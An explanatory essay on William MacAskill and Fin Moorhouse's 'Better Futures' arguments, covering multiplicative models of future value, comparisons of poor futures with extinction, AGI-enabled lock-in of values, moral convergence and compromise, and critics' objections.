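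Digital beings, or minds that run on computers, may one day far outnumber people. If people owned them like any other software, these beings might not suffer but still live much worse lives than they could have had. Developers could design them never to complain, so their owners might never think to ask whether their lives could be better. Giving them full rights is also risky, because if a million digital voters doubled in number every year, they would outnumber ten billion human voters within 14 years. Anyone who thinks human values are especially important might consider that a disaster.

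A society could also be wrong about wellbeing. Philosophers disagree about whether a good life consists of pleasant experiences, getting what one wants, or a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge. This disagreement makes little practical difference today, because good health and education make life better according to all three theories, but it would matter enormously to a civilisation that could design new kinds of minds. Such a civilisation might fill the world with beings who live in constant bliss but know nothing and love nobody. That future would be close to perfect if only experience matters, but close to worthless if friendship and knowledge matter most.

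The third mistake would be to allocate space badly. The first settlers might capture nearly all the resources that anyone will ever have. "First come, first served" would favour whoever moved fastest. Equal shares for everyone alive would give galaxies to people who had no use for them, especially if the rules restricted trade. Leaving space untouched would please some environmentalists, but on other views it would waste almost all of those resources.

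Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, an ideal society confined to the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the value it could have, though its citizens would have no reason to feel the loss.

### Why doing well in most ways may not be enough

One mistake can ruin a future if the things that make it good multiply instead of adding up. In a simple model, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of the future as the product of several independent factors, each between 0 and 1. One factor might be how well society treats digital beings, and another how varied its people are.

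If a future's value is the product of its scores on five factors, a civilisation that scores 0.7 on each gets about 0.17. It would need about 0.87 on all five to reach 0.5. With perfect scores on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth, the product is still only 0.1. If each score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future better than 99.9% of the others is worth about 0.48, or about 15 times the average.

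These results depend heavily on multiplying the scores. Averaging the five scores of 0.7 would give the future a value of 0.7. The number of factors matters too, since multiplying two scores of 0.7 gives 0.49 and multiplying ten gives 0.03. Some goods seem to multiply. For example, a larger population adds little value if the extra lives are barely worth living. Other goods seem to add, such as a society's happiness and the beauty of its mountains. The model shows how a future could look good in every respect and still fall far short, but it isn't evidence that value works this way.

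### Comparing poor futures with extinction

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) uses a short calculation to compare this problem with the risk of extinction. "Surviving" here means avoiding extinction, permanent disempowerment and any other near-total loss of value. Suppose people have an 80% chance of surviving, and a future in which they survive achieves on average 10% of its potential.

If the chance of survival is 80% and surviving futures are on average 10% as good as the best feasible one, guaranteeing survival would raise the expected value of the future by 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it by 72 points, so poor futures lose 36 times as much value as extinction does. Raising the average value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as guaranteeing survival.

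The ratio depends heavily on the assumptions. The first two rows of this table use MacAskill's figures, and the others show the ratio if the future is likely to be better or survival is less likely.

| Chance of survival | Average value if people survive | Loss from poor futures | Loss from not surviving | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.72 | 0.02 | 36 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 9,801 |
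| 80% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 |

Someone nearly as pessimistic about survival as MIRI would therefore consider the two problems equally large. MacAskill's own views are close to those in the first row.

### How an early choice could become permanent

A poor start would matter less if later generations could improve on it. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, explains how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, could prevent them from doing so. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published by Forethought, MacAskill illustrates the argument with a dominant power that wants to preserve its constitution forever:

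1. It builds an AI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. It has police and military robots obey the constitution and stop anyone from building disloyal ones.
3. It stores copies of the AI in several places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
4. As the working AI systems learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goal.

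MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant by the American constitution, instead of leaving the Supreme Court to interpret it. Two countries could make a treaty permanent in a similar way if they could inspect each other's machines. A small group that had seized power might use this method, but so might a well-meaning democracy with mistaken ideas.

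MacAskill describes several other ways values could last. People might live indefinitely and keep their power. They might design their children and their digital workers to share their opinions, so no new generation would question those opinions. A religious zealot might alter their own brain to make doubt impossible. Defending a star system may be so much easier than attacking it that the first owners could keep it forever. Sending small spacecraft to every reachable galaxy might use only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output, so settlement could begin soon after an intelligence explosion.

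A government could keep power permanently without planning to at the start. If it secures its power for ten years, it can use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the government has a 10% chance of losing power in the first period, and this chance halves in each later period. It then has about an 81% chance of never losing power. If the chance stayed at 10%, the government would eventually fall, and would have only a 35% chance of lasting ten periods.

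Sceptics reply that the effects of most decisions "wash out" over time. MacAskill answers that advanced technology could end the deaths, inventions and outside competition that have kept societies changing. Sceptics often make an exception for extinction, whose effects seem certain to last. But MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. So the case for preventing extinction, like the case against an AI takeover, depends partly on how good the civilisation that replaced ours would be.

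These mechanisms could plausibly make early choices last, but it is harder to know which choices would turn out well. A constitution that protected free debate could last as long as one that banned it, and people who lived for thousands of years might become wiser or just more stubborn.

### Would people correct their course?

People can hit a narrow target when they aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a working aeroplane, but many aeroplanes exist because engineers aim to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, examines whether people would similarly aim for the best futures.

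They might do so if superintelligent advisers helped them to think better about ethics by correcting the factual mistakes and bad reasoning that cause many moral disagreements. But people who start with slightly different values could end up far apart. Two hikers who leave the same place in different directions are still close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after 100 miles. People may also refuse the advice. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask how to achieve their goals instead of whether those goals are right.

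Moorhouse and MacAskill think this problem remains whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, the truth may be so strange that people who learn it don't want to act on it. If there aren't, people have no common answer to discover, and what they share is too vague to settle which of countless possible futures is best.

Past moral progress offers some hope, but much of it happened because mistreated people protested, went on strike and argued for their rights. Chickens can't do this, and neither could digital beings designed to enjoy servitude.

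Wealth might also make people more generous. Once they have everything they want for themselves, even a weak wish to do good could decide how they spend the rest. Today's billionaires, however, give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6% of the $800 billion that their combined wealth of about $16 trillion would earn at a 5% return. Some selfish wishes may also have no limit, such as a wish to own as many galaxies as possible.

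Moorhouse and MacAskill place more hope in compromise. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a small minority wants to create as many happy lives as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority. Each side would get nearly everything it wanted, because the minority would give up only one galaxy in 20 billion. With superintelligent negotiators and unbreakable contracts, people might make many bargains like this.

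Such bargains work best between people who want different things. Two groups that each want to fill every galaxy with their own idea of the perfect life have much less to trade. Some people might also use threats. For example, someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture millions of them unless an animal lover handed over resources. If people carried out even a few such threats, the harm could cancel out much of the good from trade. And if only a few people held power, there might be nobody among them to bargain for the best moral views.

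These arguments made MacAskill more optimistic, but not very. He had once thought that, if people survive, the future would achieve less than 1% of its potential on average. He raised that estimate to nearly 10%, then settled on 5–10%. The estimate is a considered opinion that nobody has a way to test.

### Futures worse than nothing

A civilisation could spread enormous suffering among animals or digital beings, which could make its future worse than extinction. The product model can't represent such a future, because none of its factors can fall below zero. One commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, a LessWrong post about these essays, called it dangerous to assume that survival is always better than extinction.

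Allowing negative factors wouldn't fix the model, because two negative numbers have a positive product. A civilisation that scored −0.5 on two factors and 1 on the rest would get 0.25, as if one disaster had cancelled the other.

The omission also affects priorities. Suppose nine-tenths of surviving futures are worth 0.2 and the other tenth are worth −0.8. The average is 0.1, as in MacAskill's calculation. If the chance of survival is 80%, raising the terrible futures to 0, the value of extinction, would add 0.064 to the expected value. That is more than three times the 0.02 added by guaranteeing survival.

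In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* (2026) on the EA Forum, Moorhouse said that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep their argument focused, not because they considered them unlikely or unimportant. MacAskill estimates that suffering should count for about 4 to 10 times as much as happiness. He still suspects that pursuing good outcomes deserves priority, because he expects missed opportunities to be more common than deliberate harm, and because nobody has found a dependable way to reduce the risk of vast suffering. These reasons support working on good outcomes first, but the model is still incomplete because it omits negative futures.

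### Does the measure decide the answer?

Most people would without hesitation choose a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a gamble with a 10% chance of a best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. By Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition, anyone who thinks the utopia is the better prospect values it at more than 0.1. Assigning it a lower value might therefore seem to require rejecting the kind of judgement that defines the scale.

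The summary *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* admits that the authors' intuition strongly favours the utopia, but they think this intuition is mistaken. They argue that such a society could make many moral errors, and that it is difficult to construct a plausible moral theory that supports the intuition. These reasons don't assume the conclusion, so the argument isn't circular. But readers who trust their judgement about the gamble more than they trust abstract theories of value can reasonably reject the conclusion.

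MacAskill also distinguishes what we should hope for from what we should do. Someone could think the gamble has better prospects but that taking it with other people's lives would be wrong. This makes the view less alarming in practice, though it still implies that we should be disappointed to learn that the utopia was certain.

The scale can also make good futures sound bleak. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse called this a "missing mood". A future worth one hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one might still be vastly better than today's world, and its joys and discoveries would be just as real.

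### Moral views that are easier to satisfy

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "easygoing" if it counts many different futures as nearly the best, and "fussy" if it counts only a few. Their case against easy success depends on showing that most plausible views are fussy.

If value keeps growing in proportion to resources, a mostly-great future has to use most of the reachable galaxies in almost exactly the right way. If value has an upper limit, a mostly-great future might be easier to reach, because a modest civilisation might get close to the limit. But if the limit applies to the whole universe, humans can affect only a tiny part of the total, and within that part value still grows almost in proportion to resources.

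The limit could instead apply to the difference that humanity makes. Whether such a view is easygoing depends on how it combines good and bad. Suppose the upper and lower limits are 1 and −1, a utopia around one star scores 0.5, and misery around one star scores −0.5. If we score the good and the bad separately and then add the scores, a civilisation of 10²² star systems with one miserable system scores at most 0.5, even if all the others are perfect. On this view, almost any remaining misery rules out a near-best future.

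If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, one miserable star system hardly matters, and the view is easygoing. But imagine a future with a million galaxies of misery, exactly enough happiness elsewhere to balance them, and one utopia around a single star. On this view, that future is mostly great, even though without the utopia it would be no better than extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this makes the view implausible.

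Someone unsure which view is right could average them. If the common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on one view and 0.8 on two others, and all three get equal weight, the average is about 0.53, so the utopia just qualifies as mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this method because it assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is equally large on all three views. In the 1920s astronomers discovered that the universe was far larger than they had thought. Under this method, that discovery would have cut the weight of the unlimited view to less than a billionth in choices about anything of a known size. The objection is strong, but they acknowledge that the other methods are also disputed and sometimes lead to opposite choices.

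In the forum discussion, Moorhouse said easygoing positions were "not totally doomed". A person might care mainly about their own part of the universe and want only that the rest contain nothing repugnant. Or they might want things others would lose very little by providing, and so expect to get them by trade. Many people's values are probably closer to these than to a wish to fill billions of galaxies. The argument also doesn't cover people who think some futures can't be ranked against others.

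### What anyone can do now

MacAskill thinks the best argument against his position is doubt about whether there is anything practical to do. Even if improving the futures in which we survive were a problem 36 times as large as survival, an hour spent on it would do less good than an hour spent on survival if it made only a hundredth as much progress toward its goal. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, he writes that the case "stands or falls" with the actions it can recommend, and he presents his own list only as possibilities.

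A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* doubted that the question mattered yet. The commenter argued that people should solve alignment and make sure that whoever controls AI is decent, and that society can then take its time working out the rest. MacAskill replied that the research was exploratory and that it was still unclear how much anyone could achieve. However, the commenter's plan fails if people make irreversible choices about settling space or designing institutions before they have worked out the rest.

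Bostrom proposed that people who care about the distant future should concentrate on reducing existential risk. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) reply that this would make sense if every likely future were either nearly perfect or nearly worthless, but that many lie in between. A reader of the forum post *Against Maxipok* objected that they had refuted an unusually strong version of Bostrom's principle and then recommended alternatives they had not defended. The dispute is partly about definitions, since a future locked in at 10% might already count as an existential catastrophe under Ord's.

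Other readers asked whose idea of flourishing should win. MacAskill agrees that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. He proposes aiming for "viatopia", a society in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can thrive and people make major decisions after careful thought. Preventing rule by a small group and finding better ways to make collective decisions would both help. Someone who rejects the 10% figure could support both for more ordinary reasons. Moorhouse made a similar point in the forum discussion, saying that Forethought's topics could matter enormously within our own lifetimes.

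One participant in the discussion wanted to pause AI development immediately, so that people could work on these questions before AI began to give moral advice. Another replied that a pause might do ten times as much good later, when AI could help with the research, but worried that arguing about the date might make any pause less likely.

MacAskill's list includes explicitly temporary commitments. For example, governments could agree to divide up space under a rule that expires after 20 years unless they renew it. They would have to agree before the first ships left, because an expired rule would have little effect on settlers whom nobody could remove.
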